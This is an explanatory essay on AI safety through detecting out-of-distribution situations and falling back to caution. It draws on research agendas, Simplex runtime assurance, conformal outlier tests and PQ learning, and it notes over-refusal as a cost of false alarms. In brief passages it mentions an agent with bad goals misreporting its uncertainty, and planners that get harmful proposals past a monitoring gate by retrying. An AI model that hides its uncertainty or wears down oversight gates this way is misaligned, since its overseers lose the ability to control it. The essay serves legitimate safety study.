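# Is it easier to detect a novel situation than to act well in one?

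## The two tasks: recognising an unfamiliar situation and behaving well in it

Most current AI systems learn their behaviour from data. Developers collect examples or build a practice environment, and a learning algorithm adjusts the system until it performs well in training. Developers then deploy it in conditions that differ from those in training. Researchers call this difference distribution shift, and it can cause harm. *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a February 2026 research agenda by Benjamin Plaut of the University of California, Berkeley, gives examples. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia in one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals. A self-driving car struck a pedestrian partly because its software could not identify a person crossing the street away from a crosswalk.

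A developer who expects a system to meet situations that nothing in its training matched can aim for a system that behaves well in them, or for one that recognises them as unfamiliar and falls back on something restrictive, such as stopping, refusing or asking a person. Many safety proposals rely on recognition, on the assumption that recognising an unfamiliar situation is easier to learn, and easier to verify, than acting well in one. Everyday experience gives this assumption some support. A traveller, for example, notices that the local customs are strange well before learning to follow them. Whether the assumption holds for machines depends on what the system has to recognise and on what happens once it does.

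### A coffee robot and a vase

Plaut illustrates the problem with a robot that has learned to make coffee. During training, the work surface held only mugs and ingredients, but now a vase stands in the way. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data are consistent with all three. No reward or penalty ever depended on a vase, so a robot that sweeps vases aside would have earned the same scores as one that steers around them. More practice without vases would not distinguish the two robots.

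*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the same difficulty in a general form. For any condition that holds throughout training but not afterwards, the invented word "saferous" means safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every example of safe behaviour in the training data is then also an example of saferous behaviour. For the coffee robot, the condition is that the surface is clear.

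The developer could add vases to the training data, but the next unfamiliar situation will involve something else. Plaut considers it impractical to cover every situation in advance, partly because new situations arise that were not possible at the time of training. *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* (2026) reaches the same conclusion about general-purpose robots.

In the example, the robot has to notice that the vase is new and then know what to do about it. To notice the vase, it can compare the present camera image with the images from training, and the developer can supply both. To know what to do, it needs to know what the vase's owner wants, which none of those images contain. Noticing is plainly the easier task if any difference from training counts as novel. But on the same morning the light falls at a new angle, the milk comes in a new carton and one of the mugs has a chip,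 and a robot that halted for each of these would never finish making the coffee. A useful detector therefore has to pick out the novelties that matter, and this already requires some of the knowledge needed to behave well.

Behaving well may demand less than it seems to. A robot with a settled habit of touching nothing it does not need would leave an unfamiliar vase standing without registering it as new. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that is rewarded only for moving a box across a room and has a vase in its path. One remedy they consider is a general penalty on side effects, which a system might learn over many tasks. They reason that side effects may be more similar across tasks than goals are, since a painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture. If they are right, part of what it takes to behave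 well around new objects carries over from familiar ones.

### The parts of a detect-and-fall-back system

A system's scope is the set of situations that its developers built, trained and approved it to handle. For the coffee robot, that is a clear surface with mugs and ingredients. A novel situation is one that differs in some respect from everything in the system's training, whether or not the difference matters, so the chipped mug is as novel as the vase. Engineers usually use a statistical substitute for novelty. They call an input out-of-distribution, or OOD, if it comes from a different probability distribution than the training data. Even with this definition, it is hard to tell whether a single input is OOD. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened the test pictures for an image classifier step by step. Accuracy fell from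 93.7% to 80.4%, then to 55.2% and 37.9%, but no step marks where the pictures stop being ordinary.

The detector is the component that classifies a situation as in or out of scope, and it can be separate from the model or part of it. It typically computes a score for each input and flags the input if the score passes a threshold. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) built a simple detector for software that finds the runway in pictures from a landing aircraft. It measures four properties of each picture, including brightness and colour saturation, and flags the picture if any of them lies in the extreme tail of the values in the training pictures, for example the outermost 1%. That percentage sets the threshold, so a larger percentage produces more flags.

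A system's fallback is what it does after a flag. It may refuse, stop, ask for help or hand over control. The counterpart in formal work is abstaining, which means giving no answer or taking no action on an input. A design is fail-closed if doubt leads to the restrictive default. For example, a fail-closed coffee robot moves only when it has a positive sign that the surface is familiar.

Detectors make two kinds of error. A false alarm is an input that the detector flags even though the system would have handled it acceptably. In chatbots, false alarms lead to over-refusal, where the system declines acceptable requests that it could have served. A miss is an input that the detector lets through and the system then handles badly. The hardest misses to prepare for are unknown unknowns, which are kinds of situation that nobody thought of and that the system does not register as uncertain.

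| | The system would have behaved acceptably | The system would have behaved badly |
|---|---|---|
| **The detector flags the input** | False alarm: the robot halts for a milk carton that it would have steered around | Correct catch: the robot halts before it breaks the vase |
| **The detector does not flag the input** | Correct pass: the robot makes coffee | Miss: the robot breaks the vase |

The detector determines an input's row in the table, and the system's own behaviour determines its column. Moving the detector's threshold shifts inputs between rows in both columns, so a more sensitive setting reduces misses but increases false alarms. Improving the system's behaviour shifts inputs from the right-hand column to the left. This also reduces misses, but it turns correct catches into false alarms unless the detector changes too.

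The runway experiment illustrates how the four cells can fill up. Dario and colleagues ran three detectors in series on 2,212 synthetic landing pictures: a rule check on the aircraft's position and angle, the picture statistics described above, and a check on the internal activity of the runway-finding network. The network made an error on 20.2% of the pictures. The detectors caught the error on 9.7% of all pictures and missed it on 10.5%. They raised false alarms on 31.1% and correctly accepted the remaining 48.7%. They therefore caught about half of the errors but rejected nearly two in five of the pictures that the network had handled correctly, a rejection rate that Dario and colleagues consider too high for safety-critical use. They chose simple detectors to illustrate the approach, so these figures are not an upper limit on what detection can achieve.

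A detector can recognise novelty perfectly and still make both kinds of error, because both concern the system's behaviour. Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect OOD detector using their knowledge of which test images came from outside the training distribution. In the 18 tests where those images showed new kinds of object, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of the classifier's errors, and the ones it missed were on familiar images. In tests with blurred or brightened images, it caught a smaller share and also rejected many images that the classifier had labelled correctly. Guérin and colleagues therefore propose grading detectors on the errors they catch. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set thresholds, uses the same criterion.

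### Three meanings of "easier"

Saying that detection is easier than good behaviour can mean that it takes less data or computation to learn, is easier to check before deployment, or does less harm when it goes wrong. Detection may be easier in one of these senses but not another, even for a single system. Suppose the coffee robot may move only when its camera image closely matches a stored picture of the clear surface. That detector takes almost no learning and is simple to check, but it halts the robot whenever the light changes.

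The robot's detector has one clear advantage in learning, because it can train on ordinary kitchen footage, whereas good behaviour around vases requires information about vases. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) give another reason to expect good behaviour to be hard to learn. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, they analysed a standard mathematical model of control and proved that in many cases the mapping from a task to its best controller has a higher Lipschitz constant when the controller must also be safe. This means that a small change in the task can require a larger change in the controller, which makes the mapping more complicated to learn. However, they compared safe action with plain action, so their result doesn't show how hard a detector would be to learn in the same setting and supports only half of the claim.

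How easily a detector can be checked depends largely on its kind. Dario and colleagues point out that engineers can verify and certify a detector made of explicit rules, such as a rule that the aircraft's roll must stay within 10 degrees of level. A learned detector for every kind of surprise is harder to check. According to *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022), developers can measure such a detector's false-alarm rate but cannot put an absolute number on its catch rate, because they have no representative sample of out-of-scope inputs. For example, the maker of the coffee robot can film a thousand clear kitchens but cannot collect a representative sample of the surprises the robot might meet.

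In the kitchen example, detection looks like a good way to limit harm, since a false alarm means going without a cup of coffee and a miss may mean losing an heirloom. This assumes that the fallback itself does no damage, which may not hold for a robot that suddenly stops while carrying a heavy box, an example given by Amodei and colleagues. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023), a paper on robot control, criticises earlier work for using fallbacks specific to one application or taking their safety for granted.

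### Where the idea comes from

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* describes both tasks in its section on distributional shift. Its example is a cleaning robot that uses harsh factory-floor chemicals in an office, or tries to wash the office pets with soap because it has never encountered a pet. Amodei and colleagues consider a model that trains on one distribution, with plenty of labelled data, and then works on another with few labels or none. They say that to perform reasonably there, the model should often perform well on the new distribution and should detect when it is performing badly, ideally so that it can act conservatively or ask a human.

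The same section gives an early version of the argument that the second requirement is easier to meet. Even if the new data look nothing like the old and accurate predictions are impossible, a system that estimates its own error rate "would only need to output a large estimate for the risk". Amodei and colleagues were less confident about what a system should do after detection. A system that asks for help may not be able to work out what to ask, and in an emergency there may be no time for an answer.

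*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out eight research problems for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. One of them, inductive ambiguity identification, is to train systems to detect when the training data leave the right answer open, and to tell their operators. The paper illustrates this with an old parable about a neural network that was meant to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the Soviet tanks in its training pictures stood in sunshine and all the American ones under cloud, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. A better system would detect that it had never been shown a Soviet tank on a cloudy day and alert its operators.

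One method, "Knows What It Knows" learning, keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the data so far and answers only when all of them agree. Given a bright picture of an American tank, the hypothesis about tank type and the hypothesis about brightness produce different answers, so the system asks for a label. The method tests for disagreement rather than novelty, so it would flag the vase but not a new milk carton if every remaining hypothesis gave the same instruction about the carton. Efficient versions exist only for simple sets of hypotheses, and the method's guarantees require that one hypothesis in the set be correct.

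Conservative concepts, another of the eight problems, is about making a system cautious in what it counts as a member of a category. A system that has seen 10,000 screwdrivers and 10,000 other objects should produce a fairly average screwdriver when told to make one. It should avoid extreme cases, such as a minuscule screwdriver, without limiting the category to the 10,000 examples it has seen. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), which announced the agenda, contrasts this proposal with ambiguity identification, using the example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge understocked and has a cat within reach. A robot that identifies ambiguity notices that the answer to "Are cats food?" is unclear and pauses to consult a person. A robot with conservative concepts assumes that cats are not food and carries on. It needs nobody on call, though MIRI admitted that it was unclear how to formalise the reasoning.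 Taylor and colleagues suggest counting only the unambiguous cases as members of the category, in which case the robot would still have to detect ambiguity.

Later agendas continued to pair a detector with a cautious default. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) lists triggering fail-safes during unexpected events as one use of anomaly detection. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) describes detectors that send unusual cases to human review or switch the system to a conservative fallback policy.

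Plaut's agenda is a current and unusually explicit version of this approach. He accepts that distribution shift will happen and that no training will make a system generalise correctly every time, because cases like the vase are ambiguous. Constant human supervision does not scale and may be too slow to check each action, and a supervising AI could itself misgeneralise. He therefore wants agents to recognise when they are uncertain or out-of-distribution, ask for help, and do nothing or follow a safe fallback until help arrives. One person could then oversee many systems.

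This gives him two research questions, how to detect the shift and what to do afterwards. His results so far on these questions include theorems on when an agent can learn safely with or without a mentor, and experiments in the video game CoinRun, where established out-of-distribution detectors did poorly. Plaut notes that researchers have studied detection far more in image classification than in agents that act, even though agents carry larger risks. He concedes that an agent with bad goals would probably misreport its uncertainty and avoid asking. He therefore argues for using the method in training, where the designer can give the agent a reason to ask by leaving it uncertain about its objective.

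## The argument that detection is the smaller task, and how far it can be verified

According to Amodei and colleagues, one reason to expect detection to be the smaller task is that a system can report a high risk without knowing the right answer. The fuller argument for detect-and-fall-back designs has four premises.

1. A detector outputs a single bit, familiar or unfamiliar, whereas a system that acts well has to choose among many actions.
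2. A detector needs to know only what training looked like, whereas good conduct in a new situation needs information that training did not contain.
3. Errors towards caution are cheap, because the fallback is safe.
4. Developers can check a detector on its own, without checking everything the system might do.

A task with a yes-or-no answer can still be hard. Deciding whether a contract is enforceable, for example, can take as much legal knowledge as drafting it. The short answer makes the task easier only if there is an easy way to get it right. Checking whether a list is in order takes less work than sorting it, because a single pass is enough. Detecting novel situations is similarly easy if some simple feature separates the situations the system can handle from those it cannot.

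The premise about information is weaker for a detector that must pick out the differences that matter, as the coffee robot's must, than for one that may flag any difference. Detection also has a statistical limit. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) notes that error-free detection is impossible in general if the familiar and novel distributions overlap.

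Caution has few drawbacks only if there is a safe fallback and people tolerate the false alarms. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) compares false alarms in a lift and an F-16 fighter. A lift whose doors reopen for no reason is a minor inconvenience to passengers, who can take the stairs. In an F-16 with a system that automatically pulls the aircraft out of dives, one false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off, according to a pilot interviewed during its development. They would then lose its protection in real emergencies.

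### A factory robot at the emergency exit

The premises appear together in an online forum thread titled *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*. One participant proposed that all AI agents should carry out a controlled shutdown if the input lies outside the training distribution. In the participant's example, a humanoid robot in a factory drops a part and opens the emergency exit while trying to retrieve it. Its camera now shows daylight, open sky and buildings, none of which it saw in training, so a simpler, lower-level routine takes control and stops the hardware.

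The proposed detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress its inputs and then reconstruct them. After training on factory scenes, it reconstructs such scenes well but loses much of an outdoor scene in compression. The detector's score is the size of that loss. The developer needs only factory footage to build it and a single threshold to operate it.

Another participant replied that "off-distribution" would probably be "not quite the right one for the job" as a concept. Suppose the factory installs a new machine with its own AI. The robot has never worked alongside another AI, so its training may not have prepared it to behave well there. But the machine may look and move enough like ordinary equipment for the autoencoder to compress it without much loss. The original worry was that a network's abilities might carry over to new situations in unintended ways, and the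 autoencoder is also a network. It might represent the new machine as something familiar, even though the two call for different treatment.

The open door is an easy case because almost the whole picture changes. The new machine changes little in the picture but may change a good deal about what the robot should do. Repainting the factory walls would change much of the picture but little about what the robot should do.

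The first participant then suggested adding a second detector. The robot would predict its next few camera frames, compare them with what it saw, and shut down if the errors added up to far more than they did in simulation. This would catch a machine that looked ordinary but moved strangely. But it would react only after something unexpected had begun, and the robot could predict a machine's movements perfectly and treat it wrongly anyway. The participant was also unsure how to add up the errors robustly.

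### The Simplex architecture

Handing control to a simple stopping routine is an established pattern in control engineering. Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described it in a 2001 article as the Simplex architecture. In *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a slide presentation of that article, Foo summarises its reasoning. Complexity causes bugs and every budget is finite, so engineers will not find all the faults in a complex component. They can still use it safely if a simple, reliable component guarantees the critical requirements.

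*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) illustrates this with sorting. Suppose engineers have proved that a slow sorting program is correct but cannot prove it for a fast one. They run the fast program inside a wrapper that lets it rearrange the items but not add, delete or alter any. A checker then makes one pass through the result to see whether it is in order. If the result is wrong or late, the slow program sorts the items instead. The combination always sorts correctly, whatever the fast program does, and would even if a person took the fast program's place.

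A controller's commands are harder to check than a sorted list, because it may be impossible to tell whether a command is correct. Simplex therefore checks where the command would take the system. Engineers first specify the system's limits, such as a maximum engine speed. They then design a simple controller and compute its recovery region, the set of states from which it can keep the system within the limits and bring it back to its target. For systems that linear equations describe well enough, the region is an ellipsoid, and standard software can find the largest one that fits inside the limits. A more complex controller normally runs the system. If one of its commands would take the system out of the recovery region, a monitor rejects the command and the simple controller takes over.

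The recovery region has to be smaller than the region the limits allow. For example, a car one metre from a wall at full speed has not hit anything yet, but it can no longer stop. Hobbs and colleagues work through this case. A car with speed v and maximum braking a needs a distance of v²/2a to stop, so it is in the recovery region as long as the wall is at least that far away. If v is 20 metres per second and a is 8 metres per second squared, the distance is 25 metres. The monitor only has to evaluate this formula, no matter how sophisticated the software driving the car is.

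Aircraft use the same pattern. The Boeing 777 has a complex flight controller developed for it and a second one based on the 747's control laws, which by 2008 had been in use for over 25 years. Sha explains that while the first controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions in which the second can keep it stable. The F-16's ground-collision system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled level and pulled up now. If that path, with a safety margin, touches the terrain in its digital map, the system carries out the manoeuvre. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a tight turn, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system took over and recovered it less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

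Hobbs and colleagues note that verifying such a guard is generally simpler than verifying the controller it guards, because the guard has no performance goals to meet. Verifying the guard also does not take more work when the controller becomes more complex, and engineers need not repeat it when the controller changes. This is good evidence for the fourth premise, at least in flight control.

The Simplex precedent supports the claim that checking an action's consequences against a known safe region is easier than choosing the best action. It is weaker evidence that novelty is easy to detect, because a Simplex monitor does not test for novelty. The F-16's system computed that the aircraft was about to hit the ground. It did not need to detect that an unconscious pilot was unusual, and it would have done the same if such dives had been routine.

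### What open-ended tasks lack

In the classic applications of Simplex, engineers know the equations of motion, sensors report the relevant state, and safety means keeping that state within limits. These conditions sometimes fail even in traditional engineering. Foo notes that chemical plants typically have no precise mathematical model, so engineers may have to establish the recovery region by experiment. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha warn in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change a system's dynamics, so the original design may no longer work. Methods for computing safe regions also tend not to scale to complex systems with many variables.

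Verification has further gaps when an assistant robot runs on a language model. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, imagine a caregiver who tells such a robot to visit three rooms before 15:00, check on the residents, bring water if needed and not disturb anyone during rest periods. Braking distances determine whether the robot will hit a bed, but no comparable formula gives the states from which it can still avoid disturbing someone. Bensalem and colleagues argue that the possible failures of such agents are open-ended, so designers cannot list them in advance, and that translating informal instructions into checkable rules is still an unsolved problem.

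In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recommend Simplex for vehicles and robots that contain large general-purpose models, with a monitor that checks explicit conditions wherever engineers can state them. They concede that even a requirement like "maintain a safe distance" is precise only in a specified context, and that for many open-ended tasks safety is difficult even to specify. The monitor also depends on a neural network's description of the scene. If the network leaves out a pedestrian, the monitor can check its conditions correctly and still miss the danger. Where no formula gives the boundary, engineers can set thresholds from tests, but Zheng and colleagues stress that such a threshold is empirical evidence, not a formal guarantee.

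In open-ended tasks, the designer can't compute the recovery region, the set of states from which the system could still recover. The designer uses a novelty detector instead and takes resemblance to the training data as a sign of safety. The proofs behind Simplex do not apply to this check.

Even a perfectly designed monitor is limited by what it can observe. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, proved a bound for any gate that permits or blocks a system's proposed actions. Take two states that require different decisions, such as a factory with an ordinary machine and one with a machine that the robot should keep away from. Let δ measure how well the gate's observations distinguish them, from 0 for not at all to 1 for perfectly. The bound can be written as

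risk ≥ usefulness − δ,

where usefulness is the probability that the gate permits the action when it is safe, and risk is the probability that it permits the action when it is not. If the two factories look identical to the gate and it permits the action 90% of the time in the harmless one, it also permits it at least 90% of the time in the dangerous one. With δ at 0.5, the risk is still at least 40%. More computing power does not help, but a better sensor would.

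### Measuring false alarms

The claim that developers can check a detector on its own is at its most convincing for false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a method that turns almost any detector's score into a test with a known false-alarm rate. For the coffee robot, the developer would set aside, say, 999 pictures of clear kitchens that the detector did not train on, and score each of them. Suppose a low score means an unusual picture. For a new picture x, the developer counts how many of the n stored pictures score as low as x or lower, and computes

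p(x) = (1 + count) / (n + 1).

The detector flags the picture if p(x) is at most 0.01. With 999 stored pictures, that happens when no more than nine of them score as low as the new one. If the new picture comes from the same distribution as the stored ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so it has a 1% chance of landing among the ten lowest and being flagged.

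The guarantee holds no matter what kitchens look like. *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) cites not having to model the data as an advantage of the method. The guarantee also holds no matter how poor the score is. A detector that gave every picture a random score would satisfy it, but would flag only 1% of vases, the same rate as for familiar pictures.

The guarantee has further limits. It holds on average over the sets of pictures that the developer might have collected, so a developer with an unlucky set could see more false alarms than promised for as long as the detector is in use. Bates and colleagues constructed a stricter version that holds for a chosen proportion of such sets, such as 95%, though it sometimes catches fewer outliers. The rate also applies to each picture, so a robot that checks one picture a second would get about 36 false flags an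 hour at the 1% setting. The developer can choose a lower rate, but the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a rate of one in 100,000 requires at least 99,999 stored pictures.

If a person has to follow up every flag, as when a bank reviews suspicious payments, the share of flags that are mistaken may matter more than the share of familiar inputs that get flagged. Bates and colleagues proved that applying the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, a standard statistical method, to these p-values keeps the share of mistaken flags below a chosen level on average.

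The promised rate covers only needless halts on familiar inputs like the stored pictures, which do not include the new milk carton. As kitchens change, the robot will halt more often than that rate. Developers can at least notice this and measure again, because every false alarm leaves a record of a stop that someone can investigate.

### Measuring misses

A miss leaves no such record, and measuring the miss rate in advance takes examples of novelty. If a detector misses none of n independent examples, its miss rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, a rule of thumb statisticians call the rule of three. If the true miss rate is p, the probability of n trials without a miss is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%, since any higher rate would make a run without misses even less likely. For small p, that value is close to ln(20)/n, and ln(20)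 is almost exactly 3.

Suppose the coffee robot's developer photographs 3,000 unfamiliar objects on the work surface, drawn at random from a large catalogue of household goods, and the detector flags every one. The developer can then be 95% confident that the detector misses less than about 0.1% of such objects. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula and gets 2,995 trials for the same bound.

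| Independent trials without a miss | Upper bound on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 29 | 10% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion |

The bound applies only to the population that the developer sampled, which here is the catalogue. It does not cover a cat on the counter, a kitchen full of smoke or a camera with a cracked lens. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) tested an automated evaluator on 20 components and found no false admissions. It reports that the true rate is below 13.9% under the sampling used, with no guarantee for kinds of component that the test left out.

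Drug safety has used the rule since at least 1975 for side effects that did not appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups of patients, such as an age group. Dividing the trials by kind of novelty likewise leaves less evidence about each kind. If the 3,000 photographs divide equally into ten kinds of object, each kind has 300, and the upper bound on its miss rate is about 1%. An eleventh kind that nobody thought of has no trials, so its miss rate could be as high as 100%.

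Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, measured how much worse a detector can perform on a kind of novelty that its developers did not use. They fitted detectors to the internal activity of image classifiers, using several collections of unfamiliar pictures as examples of novelty. The usual test uses half of a collection to fit the detector and the other half to test it. In a stricter test, they kept the whole collection out of the fitting. They scored both tests by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a random novel picture as more unusual than a random familiar one. Guessing scores 50%.

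A linear detector that used all of the classifier's features scored 98.91% on the ImageNet benchmark in the usual test and 91.65% in the stricter one. On CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small images, its score fell from 94.51% to 74.70%. A simple formula that Lee and Kang had not fitted to any novel pictures scored 80.84% in that stricter test. Fitting the detector to known novelties had therefore made it worse at detecting unknown ones, because it had largely learned to recognise particular collections of pictures. The score held up when they simplified the fitting to a single constant, adjusted on a collection reserved for that purpose. The stricter test still samples only from collections that somebody assembled, so performance in the field could be lower than even 74.70%.

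### Testing the detector apart from the system

Suppose a developer does have a good sample of novel situations, and finds that the robot would behave badly in 10% of them and the detector misses 20%. If the two failures were independent, they would coincide in 2% of cases. *R-BED* advises against assuming independence without evidence. Without that assumption, the combined rate can be anything from 0 to 10%, reaching 10% if the detector misses every situation the robot gets wrong. This is plausible because a situation that resembles training on the surface, like the new machine in the factory, can cause both failures.

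Separate testing also goes wrong when the system can try again, as many AI planners do by proposing another action after a rejection. Wan and colleagues consider a gate that wrongly admits 5% of harmful proposals. If its errors are independent and all the proposals are harmful, the chance that one gets through is 40% after ten attempts and 92% after fifty. This can happen without any intent to deceive, as long as the planner keeps proposing different actions. Wan and colleagues suggest that the gate work out the whole set of permissible actions before it receives any proposal, and control the probability that this set contains even one harmful action. They proved that this kind of guarantee is necessary and sufficient to keep out harmful proposals regardless of which system makes them. Their method again requires a computable safe region.

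### What tests of conduct can establish

The same arithmetic applies if a developer gives up on detection and tests the system's behaviour directly. Three thousand acceptable runs bound the rate of bad behaviour at about 0.1%, again only for the kinds of situation in the sample. Civil aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that certifying a rate of one in a billion by sampling alone takes about three billion failure-free runs. If engineers can prove a program correct on all but a thousandth of its inputs, weighted by how often they occur, they need only about three million runs on the remainder.

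*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) reaches a corresponding conclusion about red-teaming of AI models, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. Below a certain rate of harm, a developer cannot run enough tests for a clean result to be informative evidence of safety. A stricter judge that also counts borderline responses may solve this, because it makes countable events common enough for tests to detect.

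Developers who test how a system acts can estimate the chance of a kind of failure that nobody foresaw. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953 for estimating the chance that the next animal a naturalist sees belongs to a new species. The classic estimate is the share of sightings whose species has appeared only once. If 1,000 test sessions with a coding agent produce five kinds of failure that each occurred exactly once, the chance that the next session brings a new kind is about 0.5%. Li and colleagues developed an upper bound on this chance that remains valid however often the developer checks it and whenever testing stops. On a dataset of real coding sessions, it was tighter than bounds based on the classic estimate.

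The method requires test sessions drawn from the same distribution as later use, or from one that differs in a known way, but it doesn't require a list of possible failures. Someone must also judge whether each session contains a failure and whether the failure is of a new kind. A change in how people use the agent would invalidate the bound, just as a new kind of object invalidates the detector's bound.

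As long as the pattern of use stays the same, recorded sessions make it easier to verify that a system acts well than that it detects novelty. The sessions include novel situations about as often as they occur in use, so a bound on the overall failure rate already accounts for them. A detector's miss rate is harder to establish because it can be measured only on novel situations, which are rare in ordinary use. If one situation in 1,000 is novel, 3,000 recorded situations contain about three, and a detector that catches all three could still have a miss rate as high as 63% at 95% confidence. Collecting 3,000 novel situations would take about three million recordings.

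The developer could instead test the detector and the system together on ordinary use, and count only the cases in which the system behaved badly and the detector raised no flag. Three thousand sessions without such a case would bound the rate at 0.1%. But someone would have to judge the system's behavior in every unflagged session, which is the work that checking the detector alone was supposed to avoid.

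## What learning theory proves about abstaining and answering

Learning theory studies how much data and computation a system needs to learn when to abstain, whereas testing measures how well a finished detector works. Some theoretical results directly compare these requirements with those for learning to answer.

Suppose a system has to predict from the dose of a drug whether a patient will improve. In its training data, nobody improved on doses up to 0.3 milligrams and everybody improved on doses from 0.6 to 1 milligram, with no doses in between. The system assumes that patients improve if and only if the dose is at least some threshold t. Every t above 0.3 and up to 0.6 fits the data. If the system answers only where all these rules agree, it abstains between 0.3 and 0.6. It answers at 5 milligrams, five times the largest dose in training, because every rule predicts improvement there.

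A detector that measures distance from the training data does the opposite. If it flags doses more than 0.2 from all training doses, it passes 0.45, which is 0.15 from the nearest one, even though the data don't determine the answer there. It flags 5.0, which is 4 away, even though the threshold assumption determines the answer.

Disagreement is the better signal only if that assumption is true, and 5.0 milligrams may in fact be a dangerous overdose. If the true rule is an interval, with patients improving only between 0.5 and 2 milligrams, the system would be wrong at 5.0 even though all its remaining rules agree. A system that also considered intervals would abstain on every dose above 1 milligram. One that considered every conceivable rule would abstain on every dose it had not seen, because some rules that fit the data would predict improvement at that dose and others would not. The set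 of rules a system considers therefore determines both how cautious it is and whether it can answer anything new, as with the "Knows What It Knows" method in MIRI's agenda.

### Abstaining under arbitrary shift

In 2020 Shafi Goldwasser, Adam Kalai, Yael Kalai and Omar Montasser introduced PQ learning, a model in which new inputs may differ from the training inputs in any way. Kalai and Kanade define it as follows in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2021). The learner receives labelled examples from P, the distribution of training inputs, and unlabelled examples from Q, the distribution of new inputs. One unknown rule f, from a known class of rules, gives the right answer for both. The model therefore excludes cases where the right answer for the same input changes, such as when a drug stops working in a new hospital.

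The learner produces a classifier h that answers 0 or 1 or abstains, written ⊥. With high probability, h must satisfy two conditions for a chosen tolerance ε:

- **Few errors on new data:** the probability that h answers a random input from Q wrongly is at most ε.
- **Few abstentions on familiar data:** the probability that h abstains on a random input from P is at most ε.

In symbols, the two conditions are Pr_Q[h(x) ≠ f(x) and h(x) ≠ ⊥] ≤ ε and Pr_P[h(x) = ⊥] ≤ ε. A classifier can trivially meet the first alone by always abstaining, or the second alone by always answering.

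Without the option to abstain, the task is impossible in general. Suppose every patient in the new hospital receives 0.45 milligrams. Thresholds of 0.4 and 0.5 both fit the training data perfectly, and any prediction at 0.45 is wrong under one of them. More patients from the old hospital would not help, because none of them received 0.45. The unlabelled examples include the new doses but not their outcomes. A selective classifier can abstain at 0.45 and satisfy both conditions, because that dose never occurs in the training distribution.

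It may seem odd to limit abstentions on familiar data when the system will work on new data. But no learner can promise few abstentions on Q if Q may have nothing in common with P. The definition does give an indirect limit:

abstention rate on Q ≤ abstention rate on P + distance between P and Q.

The distance is total variation, the largest difference between an event's probability under P and its probability under Q. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If 80% of the new patients receive doses distributed as in training and 20% receive doses in the gap, the distance is 0.2. With ε at 1%, the classifier abstains on at most 21% of the new patients. If none of the new inputs resemble the old ones, it may abstain on all of them, so PQ learning limits errors in a completely novel situation but doesn't guarantee that the classifier will answer.

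Goldwasser and her co-authors showed that PQ learning is possible with an algorithm called Rejectron. It fits a classifier to the labelled training data, then searches for other classifiers that agree with the first on that data but disagree with it on the new data, and abstains where they disagree. This is a practical form of the dose system's rule, because the algorithm uses the unlabelled examples to determine where to look for disagreement.

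Kalai and Kanade's own algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, is closer to a novelty detector. It also fits a classifier first, but then trains further classifiers to tell new inputs from training inputs, and abstains on those that are clearly new. Before training these further classifiers, it has to divide the inputs by the first classifier's answers. Kalai and Kanade show why with a small example. The training inputs are two opposite points on a circle, the new data add two more opposite points, and the allowed rules are straight lines through the centre. Such a line always puts opposite points on different sides, so it can't have both training points on one side and both new points on the other. After the division, each part contains one training point and one new point, and a line can separate them. In this example, a detector limited to the same kind of rule as the classifier can't pick out the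 new points without using the classifier's answers.

### How much computation abstaining takes

Kalai and Kanade note that, if computation is ignored, the number of examples PQ learning needs is polynomially related to the number ordinary (PAC) learning needs. The larger differences are in computation, where they place PQ learning between PAC learning and agnostic learning. In PAC learning, new inputs come from the training distribution and every label follows a rule in the class. In agnostic learning, the labels may contain arbitrary errors, and the learner has to do nearly as well as the best rule in the class.

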